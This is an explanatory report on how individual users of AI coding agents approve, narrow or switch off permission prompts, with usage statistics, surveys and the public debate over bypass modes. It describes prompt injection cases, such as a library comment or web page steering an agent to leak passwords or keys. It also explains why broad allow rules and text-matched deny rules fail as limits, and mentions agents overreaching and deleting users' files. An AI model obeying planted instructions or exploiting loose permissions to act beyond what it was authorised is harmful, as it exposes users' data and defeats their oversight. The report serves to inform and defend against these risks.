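# Skipping permission prompts: approval fatigue and unattended running among individual users of AI agents

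## What does an AI agent ask permission for, and how are the prompts switched off?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking an action, receiving the result and acting again until the task is done. This report covers agents that write code or operate a computer. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor, Kiro (from Amazon) and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known. They can run on the user's machine, where they edit files, install software and send data over the internet. Their makers built them to stop and ask the user before taking risky actions. These requests are called permission prompts.

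Many individual users stop reviewing these prompts carefully. Some approve them without reading, some tell the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and some switch the prompts off and leave the agent running while they do something else. The user is still nominally in charge, but the agent has effective autonomy if that user would stop few or none of its harmful actions. Approving everything unread can lead to this, as can turning the prompts off.

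### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

The model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, performs the actions. When a task requires an action, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, to run a specific command, change a specific line in a file or fetch a specific page. The harness carries out the request or rejects it, and passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses, though in everyday speech people use "agent" to mean the model and the harness together.

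Anthropic states that Claude Code, the harness, enforces permissions and the model does not. Typing "never touch the live database" influences what the model attempts, but only a rule or a mode in the harness changes what can run.

The shell command is the tool call that matters most. A shell is a text interface for giving commands to an operating system, and Bash is a very common one. Any command run from a shell has the rights of the account that started it, whether the account's owner typed the command or a model wrote it. So one line can erase a home folder, read the keys to the user's servers or upload a folder of tax records. Claude Code prompts the user before its file-editing tools reach outside the project folder. But that boundary is only a prompt, as Anthropic notes, and a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can.

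A permission prompt gives the user a chance to catch overreach and prompt injection. Overreach is any action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, whatever its cause. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that redirects the agent's behaviour. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence on the page as an order. For example, a comment in a downloaded library might tell the agent to send the contents of a password file to some address. If the agent obeyed, it would issue an ordinary upload command, and the prompt would let the user see that command before it ran.

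### One failing test, prompt by prompt

A user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. A test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. Claude Code is in manual mode, so it asks permission before most actions that change something.

1. The agent lists the project's files, searches them for the name of the test and opens the ones that look relevant. No prompt appears, because manual mode allows reading inside the project folder and a fixed set of read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`.
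2. It requests `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests. This is the first prompt. The user sees a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and four possible answers. Besides a plain yes and a plain no, the user can approve and stop further questions about any command that fits the pattern `npm test *`, or approve and move the session into auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.
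3. It reads the error message and the file at fault, again without a prompt.
4. It requests a change to that file. Second prompt.
5. It requests `npm test` again to see whether the change worked. Third prompt.

That makes three interruptions for one small repair. A bare "no" also halts the agent's turn, so a user who wants it to carry on has to type a reason with the refusal. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe the same three pauses when Amazon's agent fixes a failing test. They write that each prompt was reasonable by itself, but the friction added up on longer tasks.

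The prompts also don't show everything the user is approving. `npm test` runs whatever the project's own files define as its tests, and the prompt shows only the command. By step 5 the agent has rewritten some of the code that the command will run, so the third prompt looks exactly like the first even though the user is now approving different code. To judge it properly, the user would have to remember the edit from step 4.

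Codex would normally do the same job without prompting. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it works inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files and network addresses an agent can reach. It can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. It prompts when it needs to edit a file elsewhere or use the network, for instance to download a missing library. So the number of prompts a user sees depends on how the harness is designed as well as how dangerous the task is.

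### From one approval to none

A plain "yes" approves one tool call. "Don't ask again" lasts longer than a tired user may realise. In Claude Code, choosing it for a shell command saves an allow rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. In an ordinary project, the rule applies to every later session there. If the approved line chains several commands together, one keypress can save up to five rules. Approval for file edits ends with the session. Google's *Gemini CLI settings* shows that Gemini CLI's dialog offers approval for all future sessions only if the user first enables that option.

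Users can also write allow rules by hand, with an asterisk standing for any text. The position of the asterisk determines how much a rule allows. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` lets it use every function of git, the program that stores that history, including those that discard or publish work. Claude Code checks each part of a chained command separately, so a rule that allows one command does not also allow others chained to it.

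That check doesn't help when the permitted program can itself run anything. A rule such as `Bash(python *)` permits any Python program, including one the agent has just written, and a one-line script can delete files, contact a server or start any other command on the machine. The rule therefore permits whatever the user's account permits, as does the equivalent rule for `node`, which runs JavaScript. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. Rules for tools that launch other tools have the same problem. For example, `devbox run *` also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder.

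Even a narrow-looking rule such as `npm test *` can let an agent run any code unprompted. If the agent can also edit files without asking, it can put the code in a test and then run the test.

One user's account, *Stop asking me* (2026), describes trying some eighty separate allow patterns and giving up on maintaining them. It recommends instead a rule that allows all shell commands except a short list of forbidden ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which wipes the whole disk. The setup uses a mode called `dontAsk`, in which Claude Code refuses anything the user has not approved beforehand. Anthropic suggests that mode for locked-down scripts, but it refuses very little once every shell command has been approved. The forbidden list also protects less than it appears to, because a deny rule matches the text of a command and can miss the same program called in a different form.

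Users can also accept all file edits, which is a separate step from setting rules about commands. Claude Code's Accept Edits mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder, and run shell commands that create, move or delete them there, without asking. Other shell commands still prompt. In the failing-test example, this mode would remove the prompt at step 4 but keep the prompts for the two test runs. Gemini CLI's Auto-edit mode is similar. Google's *Core concepts* defines it as allowing file changes but requiring confirmation for shell commands.

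An automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, removes far more prompts. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Kiro asks whenever its reviewer cannot decide. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the review. These rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, so the user may see fewer prompts in manual mode than expected.

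The most permissive setting is bypass mode, which runs every action without a prompt. People also call it YOLO mode, which Google says stands for "You Only Look Once". In Claude Code and in Antigravity CLI, Google's successor to Gemini CLI, the user starts it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a tutorial for beginners and developers, introduces the option under the heading "Living dangerously" and shows readers how to try it.

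Bypass modes differ in which safeguards they keep. Claude Code's bypass mode still obeys deny rules, and it still prompts before deleting certain critical folders unless the user turns off that prompt too. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can do little damage to the user's real computer. In Codex, `--ask-for-approval never` turns off the prompts but keeps the sandbox, while `--yolo` removes both. The `--yolo` setting also switches web search from OpenAI's stored index of results to live pages. OpenAI uses the stored index to reduce exposure to prompt injection, so `--yolo` removes the user's check and also exposes the agent to more of the text that the check was meant to guard against.

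### What each product does out of the box

Most of this middle ground did not exist until the spring of 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users had to choose between a default mode that needed frequent human approval and Full Access, which gave up oversight for speed. Claude Code's default at that time required approval for every file write and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in late March (Anthropic, *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI released its reviewer, Auto-review, in late April.

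The changelog in Cursor's *Run Modes* shows that Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode on 22 May, so that new users could no longer choose it, and released its own Auto-review as the recommended default a week later. A new user who wants a prompt for every action now has to pick the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty.

Anthropic announced on 7 August that auto mode would become Claude Code's default for individual subscribers and its Team plan, starting with new sessions on 14 August. Users who had pinned another default kept it. On 22 October the company said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change well beyond programmers. From Claude Code version 2.1.283 onward, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, and users have to select manual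 mode if they want it.

Google moved individual users to a different product rather than changing the defaults. Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026, a date FOSS Force (2026) reported when Google announced the change. *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (Virtualization Review, 2026) reports that these users had to move to Antigravity CLI, while organisations with enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys kept access to Gemini CLI.

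| Harness | Starting mode | When it prompts the user in that mode | Automated reviewer | Bypass mode | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (December 2026) | Auto mode | Rarely: actions under an "ask" rule, critical deletions, repeated blocks | On by default | `bypassPermissions` | Anthropic |
| Codex (mid-2026) | Ask for approval, inside a sandbox | Edits outside the project, network access | Auto-review, off by default | Full access, `--yolo` | OpenAI |
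| Cursor (November 2026) | Auto-review (recommended default) | When the agent persists with a call the reviewer blocked | On in the recommended mode | Run Everything | Cursor |
| Gemini CLI (July 2026) | `default` | File writes and shell commands | Optional security checker, off by default | `--yolo` | Google |
| Antigravity CLI (mid-2026) | `request-review` | Commands, file changes and outside services without prior approval | None among its four modes | `always-proceed` | Google |
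| Kiro (November 2026) | Asks the user | Many actions that no rule covers | "Approve for me", off by default, paid plans only | `trust-all-tools` | Giri and Raina |

OpenAI is more conservative with Codex than the other makers that have a mature automatic reviewer. Its *权限* ("Permissions") recommends the asking mode for most tasks, and the ChatGPT desktop app shows Auto-review and Full access in its menu only after the user enables them in the settings. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in folders without version control, where edits are hard to undo.

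A user can also leave the starting mode by accident. *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, describes an approval prompt with a box marked "Enable Auto-review" already ticked. Clicking Run approved the command and also changed the run mode from then on. The reply agreed that this "isn't clear enough on consent" and explained that Cursor remembers the choice once a user unticks the box. Claude Code's approval prompt also offers a way to leave the starting mode, but as a separate answer that the user has to choose.

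### Browsers and desktops

Users of agents that operate a browser or a whole desktop face the same choice, but with less information about each action. A user can read a shell command before approving it, but a click on a button marked "Continue" may close a notice or pay a bill, depending on the page. Approving every click on a long task would be impractical.

The makers therefore tend to ask about larger units, such as a website or an app. Codex requests approval when its browser tool goes to a new website, and OpenAI lets Auto-review answer in the user's place. For Computer Use, which lets the agent operate desktop applications, the user still has to approve each app. ChatGPT can show a card before it acts in a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible answers, including "Deny" and "Allow once", which are much like those a programmer sees in a terminal.

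Defaults also vary between products. Cursor has a protection that stops browser tools from running automatically, and it can force a prompt even in a mode that would otherwise run them. Gemini CLI has a setting that requires confirmation before its browser agent fills in a form or runs a script on a page, but it is off by default. In the Claude apps that Anthropic moved to auto mode from late October, an automated check approves safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another way to do the task when an action is blocked.

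## How many users have stopped approving actions one by one?

According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, most Claude Code users have at some point either turned off permission prompts or set a shell command to run without approval. About a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts already off. Amazon's figures for Kiro, published in November, are almost identical for approvals and lower for bypassing prompts. Both companies counted from their own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect.

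| Harness | Figure | What the company counted | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 93% | Permission prompts that users accepted | March 2026 | Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* |
| Claude Code | 97% | Permission prompts that users approved | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 49.5% | Active command-line users who had made a shell allow rule by hand | August 2026 | Anthropic |
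| Claude Code | 62% | Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Kiro | 15.8% | Tool calls for which Kiro asked permission | November 2026 | Giri and Raina |
| Kiro | 97.1% | Permission requests that users approved | November 2026 | Giri and Raina |
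| Kiro | 13.4% | Sessions that started with every tool trusted | November 2026 | Giri and Raina |

### People, sessions and prompts

The 25% is a share of sessions, not users, so it could come from a small group who open many sessions a day or from a larger group who use bypass mode now and then. It covers only the mode a session starts in, and users can change mode partway through. It also leaves out headless runs, in which Claude Code works from a script with nobody at the terminal to ask.

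The 62% is a share of users, and someone who clicked "don't ask again" once for a test command counts toward it just as someone who spent months in bypass mode does. At most 38% of the users Anthropic counted could still have been answering every shell prompt individually.

The allow-rule figure is harder to interpret. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had made a shell rule by hand, and Anthropic says that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also says that 5% allow any shell command and "another 43%" have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which amount to the same permission. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who made a rule by hand (48 out of every 49.5) made one that lets the agent run anything.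 If they are shares of the rule-makers, the group is about 24% of active users. On either reading, a large minority of these users had given the agent close to full control of their account without using bypass mode. They would still have seen prompts for other commands, and might reasonably have thought they were supervising.

Amazon's figures cover one week of interactive command-line sessions, and Giri and Raina don't describe the users. For every 1,000 tool calls a Kiro agent makes, users see a prompt for 158 and refuse four or five, or about one call in 220. Codex, with its sandbox, prompts users less often. In a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that 72 of every 1,000 actions would have interrupted the user in manual approval.

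An approval rate also covers only the prompts that appear. Sessions in bypass mode produce none, and neither do commands covered by an allow rule. The 97% therefore largely excludes the most impatient users and the most routine commands, which users would have approved almost every time.

The rise in approvals from 93% in March to 97% in August may not mean that users became more careless. Anthropic gives no sample or period for either number, so the two may not be comparable. Even if they are, the models may have made fewer objectionable requests, or the users who refused most often may have moved to auto mode in the meantime.

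Both companies published these figures to introduce a replacement for the prompts. Anthropic's appear in the post that made auto mode the default, and Amazon's in the launch post for "Approve for me", which charges users' plans for each action it reviews. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer, but longer runs still mean more use of its models. Each company therefore has a reason to portray manual approval as a failure. The figure is somewhat more credible because two competitors both reported 97%, but selective reporting is a bigger concern. Neither post includes how long users looked at a prompt before answering, which would be more direct evidence of attention than their answers.

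### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are approving them reflexively. That may be true, but the rate alone can't establish it, because a careful reviewer of mostly safe requests would also approve nearly all of them.

A little algebra shows how weak the link is. Call *d* the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, *c* the share of those that the user catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway, perhaps because the agent picked the wrong file. Then:

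refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Two users can have the same approval rate even if only one of them provides any protection. Suppose the first user reads everything, catches every bad request (*c* = 1) and never refuses a harmless one (*f* = 0). If 3% of requests are bad, this user approves 97%. The second user never notices danger (*c* = 0) but refuses 3% of harmless requests out of preference. If one request in a thousand is bad, this user also approves about 97%.

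When *f* is zero, the approval rates of a perfect reviewer and an oblivious one differ by exactly *d*. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and the oblivious one approves 100%. A usage log wouldn't show the difference unless somebody first worked out which requests were dangerous.

Automated reviewers, which don't get bored, also approve almost everything. OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that Trębacz and colleagues gave it. When Amazon's own staff tried "Approve for me", according to Giri and Raina, the reviewer allowed roughly 97% of the actions it examined, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. Kiro's users approved a similar share by hand. The two groups of actions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that a 97% approval rate is unremarkable for a reviewer that examines every action.

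The refusal rate limits the share of requests that users can be stopping. If more than 3% of requests deserve refusal, someone who refuses 3% must be letting some of those through. In ordinary coding work, the share that deserves refusal is probably far below 3%, so the limit is of little use.

Anthropic's better argument compares commands with plans. Claude Code can write out a plan and ask the user to approve it before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of commands, so the same people who approve almost every command evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. But the gap doesn't only reflect how closely people read, because a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command like `npm test` does. A user may reject a safe plan because it puts the new button on the wrong page.

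Independent logs support the view that users are far from passive. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its reply. They pushed back after about 46% of their messages by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. These rates were about the same in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the code. Users also tended to interrupt when Claude Code presented a finished plan. The tool call that does this made up about 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of the interruptions.

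Pushing back on an agent's work is a different kind of oversight from answering a permission prompt. Most of the pushback came after the agent had finished its turn, which is soon enough to fix a misplaced button but too late to prevent a folder from being deleted. A user in bypass mode can push back just as often as one in manual mode. A user who approves every command and then objects to half of the results therefore provides no protection against actions that can't be undone.

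The sample is also unusual. The developers volunteered, their code is public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. The dataset excludes sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely. A language model classified each message as pushback or not, and Baumann and colleagues checked its labels against human ones.

Users may also approve actions for reasons other than trust or neglect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The study applies this to harnesses that learn from past answers and prompt less often as a result. If a user approved a command forty times to get on with the work, a harness that treats those approvals as growing trust will remove the prompt, even though the user never decided that the command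 was safe to run without one.

### Permissions in public settings files

Claude Code stores a user's permissions for each project in a file named `settings.local.json`, including rules that it proposed and the user accepted. UpGuard (2026), a cybersecurity company, collected 18,470 of these files from public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and counted the rules in each one.

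| Rule in the file | What the agent may do without a prompt | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | Search for files, and run other commands on what it finds | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Delete files and folders | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Send code to the user's online repositories | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Run any Python program | 14.5% |
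| `node` | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Open a new shell and run anything | 2.6% |
| Any deny rule | Nothing: such rules forbid actions | 1.1% |

Users probably gave the least thought to the rule in the first row. `find` looks like permission to search, but it can also run another program on every file it finds, and UpGuard thinks many users allowed it without knowing that. Rules can also combine to allow more than each one suggests. Besides the 19.7% of files that allow `git push`, 32.6% allow the command that selects changes for saving and 24.5% allow the one that records them. An agent with all three permissions can write, save and publish code before anyone has read it.

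The percentages describe people who published a file that, as UpGuard notes, programmers usually tell git to leave out of a shared project. Those who publish it may be newer to the work or less careful about security, and so may grant more permissions than the average user. The sample also underrepresents users at both extremes. Those who start every session in bypass mode don't need allow rules and may leave nothing to find, while those who answer every prompt by hand never save a rule. The sample therefore consists mostly of users in between, who kept the prompts but reduced their number.

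The 1.1% figure for deny rules may also be too low because some developers keep their settings in a separate repository rather than in each project, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. A deny rule stored there protects the user but doesn't appear in the project's own file.

UpGuard counted files, not developers, and one person with ten projects can contribute ten files. Its study nevertheless describes the 4,101 files that allow deletion as 4,101 users. The press release that UpGuard (2026) issued in February goes further, announcing that one in five developers had given agents "unrestricted access to perform high-risk actions without human oversight".

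The share of people who have allowed the Python rule could be higher or lower than the 14.5% of files that contain it. If each of a developer's projects independently has a 14.5% chance of containing the rule, a developer with four projects has a 47% chance of having allowed it in at least one (1 − 0.855⁴). If a few prolific users own most of the files with the rule, the share of people could be well below 14.5%. This is one reason UpGuard's 14.5% and Anthropic's 43% need not conflict. Anthropic counted people, included interpreters besides Python, and took its figure about five months later.

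Academic researchers who have searched GitHub find far fewer permissions. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, identified 1,297 established projects set up for Claude Code, and fewer than 20% of them contained a settings file of any kind. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports a crawl of 10,008 repositories that found 6,145 agent configuration files. Only 31 of those files (0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with a third of the scripts in the same collection that run automated jobs on GitHub. The paper calls its agent figure indicative because it rests on so few cases.

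These low numbers don't show that users rarely grant permissions. Most configuration files for agents hold written instructions, such as how to build the project, so a search for permissions in them will usually find none. The permissions usually stay on each user's machine, and a bypass flag typed at the start of a session isn't recorded in the project.

A better independent count is possible, because *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) provides the full text of 18,167 configuration files from 4,738 repositories. Anyone could tally the rules in those files and group them by project. The count would still cover only what people publish, and the dataset draws on actively maintained software projects, so it is unlikely to include weekend experiments.

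### Hobbyists and employees

None of these sources separates people who use agents for themselves from people who use them at work. The academic samples come closest, but they mostly exclude the first group. Galster and colleagues required at least two contributors per project because projects with one are often personal experiments. That makes sense for a study of collaborative software, but it removes most hobbyists. UpGuard describes no such filter, so its sample probably contains many solo projects. It also contains some people with employers, since some of the rules include file paths containing the name of the user's company. UpGuard didn't count these users.

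Anthropic published one number for all users, though it could in principle divide its figures by type of subscription, as it did when it changed the default mode. Even a split by plan would be rough, because a freelancer may use an individual subscription for work and an employee may use a company account for a private project.

The limited evidence suggests that professional experience doesn't prevent people from skipping approval prompts. In internal traffic at OpenAI, which builds such agents, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of users who allowed every command beginning with the word `python`. One employee's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which lets the agent start a second agent with no prompts or sandbox. New Claude Code users also let everything through automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's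 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

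## Why do people switch the prompts off?

The most obvious reason is that prompts slow the work down. Users also say that prompts often don't tell them whether a command is safe, that they have come to trust the agent, and that a mistake on their own computer would do little harm. Carelessness explains less than one might expect, since a 2026 survey of developers found that people who review code carefully were about as likely as everyone else to approve actions they hadn't examined, and people who knew of security incidents were more likely to.

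### The cost of waiting

A task that needs 200 tool calls would produce about 32 prompts at Kiro's rate of about 16%. If each call takes ten seconds, including the time the model needs to choose it, and a user who stays at the screen answers each prompt in five, the prompts take up 160 seconds and lengthen the task from 33 minutes to 36.

If the user does something else and checks in every ten minutes, the agent works for about a minute after each approval, then stops at the next prompt and waits. The task now takes 32 visits, or five hours and twenty minutes, though the agent still does only 33 minutes of work and the clicks still take under three minutes in total. Even a user who takes two minutes to answer each notification adds more than an hour of waiting.

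Allow rules help someone at the keyboard by reducing the number of prompts, but someone who wants to leave gets most of the benefit only when no prompts remain. At the rate that Trębacz and colleagues measured among Codex users at OpenAI, the same task would produce about 14 prompts and still take two hours and twenty minutes. A single prompt can ruin an overnight run if it appears five minutes after the user goes to bed. This is probably one reason people use bypass mode even when a longer list of rules would have removed most of the prompts.

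Users complain about both problems. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro user who wrote that constant approvals on long tasks kill "momentum", and an Amazon employee who counted 15 requests while the agent set up one workspace, some for commands as basic as listing a folder. Giri and Raina say many users turned on `trust-all-tools` after enough prompts like these.

### What users say about their own habits

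*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 with questions based on the interviews. The 107 who had noticed permission prompts, or weren't sure whether they had, answered questions about them and could tick more than one answer.

| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
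| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming requests | 33.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Being more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Refusing blanket permission and preferring to answer each time | 22.4% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |

The researchers suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than a third, because people tend to flatter themselves on questions like these. The team recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. The survey also can't separate users of one harness from users of another.

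The interviews give a better idea of why attention drops. One practitioner said that approving everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things: "So after that, I stopped caring". A third, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. Experiments on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, would predict the second reaction, but the third has more to do with deadlines than with prompts.

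Some users stop reading permission prompts because reading them doesn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks as routine as `npm test` and reveals as little about what it will run. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports the paper covers about agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the harness approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't show how often users approve things they don't understand.

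Trust also grows with use. In the survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if experience or reputation had led them to trust the tool or its maker. Experience and reputation are reasonable grounds for judging whether an agent usually does good work, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a user would have a 74% chance of seeing none in the first 300 (0.999³⁰⁰). After 300 harmless prompts, the user might well conclude that the next 700 would be harmless too.

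The 30.8% who take more care at work believe they have little to lose elsewhere. Several interviewees also relaxed when the agent ran in a controlled environment. This is a better reason, because the environment limits the damage even if the user is wrong about what the machine contains. Many home computers hold more than the project their owners consider unimportant. The account used for a weekend game may also have a logged-in browser, saved keys and family photographs.

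### Careful developers approve unread actions too

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about a third of them freelance or independent. They recruited through social media and Prolific, a paid-survey platform, in August and September 2026, and discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. They asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review, from reading secret files to running destructive commands.

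Of the 203, 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Some of this is sensible, because a familiar and harmless command doesn't need much study. The survey didn't ask about allow rules, so it can't show how many risky actions ran without a prompt.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. A reviewer can return to finished code, while a user has to answer a prompt in the middle of a task and predict what a command will do. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed,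 less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to approve more. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who knew of none. The odds ratio was about 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 6.38. Heavy users probably hear about more of these problems and also approve more, but the ratio was still 2.76 after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

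The survey doesn't establish that horror stories make people reckless. It took place at one time, so it can't show which came first, and someone who approves without reading may be more likely to run into an incident. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* reported becoming more cautious after reading such stories. But the odds ratio is evidence against the idea that users would read the prompts if they knew the risks. Wu and colleagues also found no link between how worried developers were and whether they used safeguards.

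Habit may matter more than the task. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing or planning, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Knowing who is supervising is therefore a better guide to the agent's freedom than knowing whether the work is documentation or security. Developers may still take the task into account, because the remaining 70.3% includes individual differences in how they treat each activity, as well as measurement error. Harnesses may encourage developers to give agents similar autonomy across activities, since users often choose one mode for a whole session or project.

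### The public argument over bypass mode

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued both for and against `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco. The audience cheered his argument for always using the flag, but not his argument for never using it.

His argument for bypass mode is that it feels like a different product. The default mode at the time needed constant attention, but in bypass mode he could hand over a tedious problem and leave. In one example, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to work on unusual hardware. It needed three further instructions from him, and he had breakfast while it worked. He described this project and two others as side quests that he would not have made a priority. Time saved on planned work therefore understates the value of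 bypass mode to him, because he would never have done some of these jobs otherwise.

Willison's objection to switching the prompts off is prompt injection, a term he coined. If an agent can reach private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker who controls some of that text can have the data sent to them. His example is a web page with a friendly request for help "debugging", which could lead an agent to collect the user's access keys and put them in a web address belonging to the attacker. He concludes that people should run agents freely but inside a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer.

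His own examples mostly followed that advice. The 40-minute job ran in a fresh container (an isolated environment) on a separate machine. The other two began in Anthropic's cloud service, though he later moved one to his laptop. The examples are good evidence for leaving an agent alone, but much weaker evidence for doing so on a computer full of personal files. In 2025, users needed bypass mode to walk away from Claude Code, but its auto mode now gives them much of that freedom.

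Jim Fisher, an engineer at the note-taking app company Granola, claims in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* that a person who keeps the prompts on is a more dangerous colleague than one who turns them off. He describes approving a script, approving its first run, reading a small fix and approving the next run. After ten approvals have been fine, he assumes the next one probably is too. He is then effectively in bypass mode, except that he has to sit at the keyboard.

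Fisher's alternative is to treat the agent like a new employee. A company gives an employee an account and has each service check what that account may do, rather than reading every script the employee writes. Fisher imagines two colleagues, Bob, who keeps the prompts on, and Alice, who skips them. He worries more about Bob, because Bob's caution suggests that his machine holds credentials he wouldn't trust the agent with, and one day Bob will approve the wrong thing. Fisher argues that skipping the prompts forces Alice to build proper limits.

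Bypass mode doesn't force Alice to build safeguards, because it starts as easily on a laptop with every password saved as in a locked-down container. If Fisher were right about her, people who gave agents more freedom would also tend to use more safeguards. Wu and colleagues made 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards and found no significant link in any of them. An autonomy rating isn't the same as bypass mode, and the sample may have been too small to detect a weak link, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that Alice has built any safeguards.

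Fisher's comparison also gives Alice limits that Bob lacks. If both machines had the same limits, Bob's prompts could only add protection, though perhaps very little. The model also fits a company better than a home. An employer can give an agent its own restricted account, but a hobbyist usually runs it under their own account, with access to everything they own. Checks by online services won't stop such an agent from deleting local files. Still, Fisher seems right on a narrower point, that skipping prompts inside a real boundary is safer than clicking through them without one.

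People in the AI safety community have also criticised some of their own members for setting a bad example by running agents without restrictions. The usual defence is that nothing catastrophic has happened. As of January 2026, the critics accepted that a user would probably be fine, but they worried that models improve every few months while the habit stays the same, so users drift into risks they never decided to take. They think anyone willing to risk losing their files should say so explicitly and notice when the risk changes.

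Another defence of skipping prompts is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Critics reply that the benefits are easy to count while the risks stay invisible until something goes wrong, so an informal weighing will always favour the agent. They would rather set a hard limit on the damage first and then work as fast as possible within it. Some people also argue that only the arrival of superintelligent AI matters, which makes one person's settings beside the point, but an agent can leak data or run malicious code without being superintelligent. Defenders answer that a wrecked computer is its owner's problem, and much of the argument depends on whether that is true.

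### When ignoring a prompt is rational

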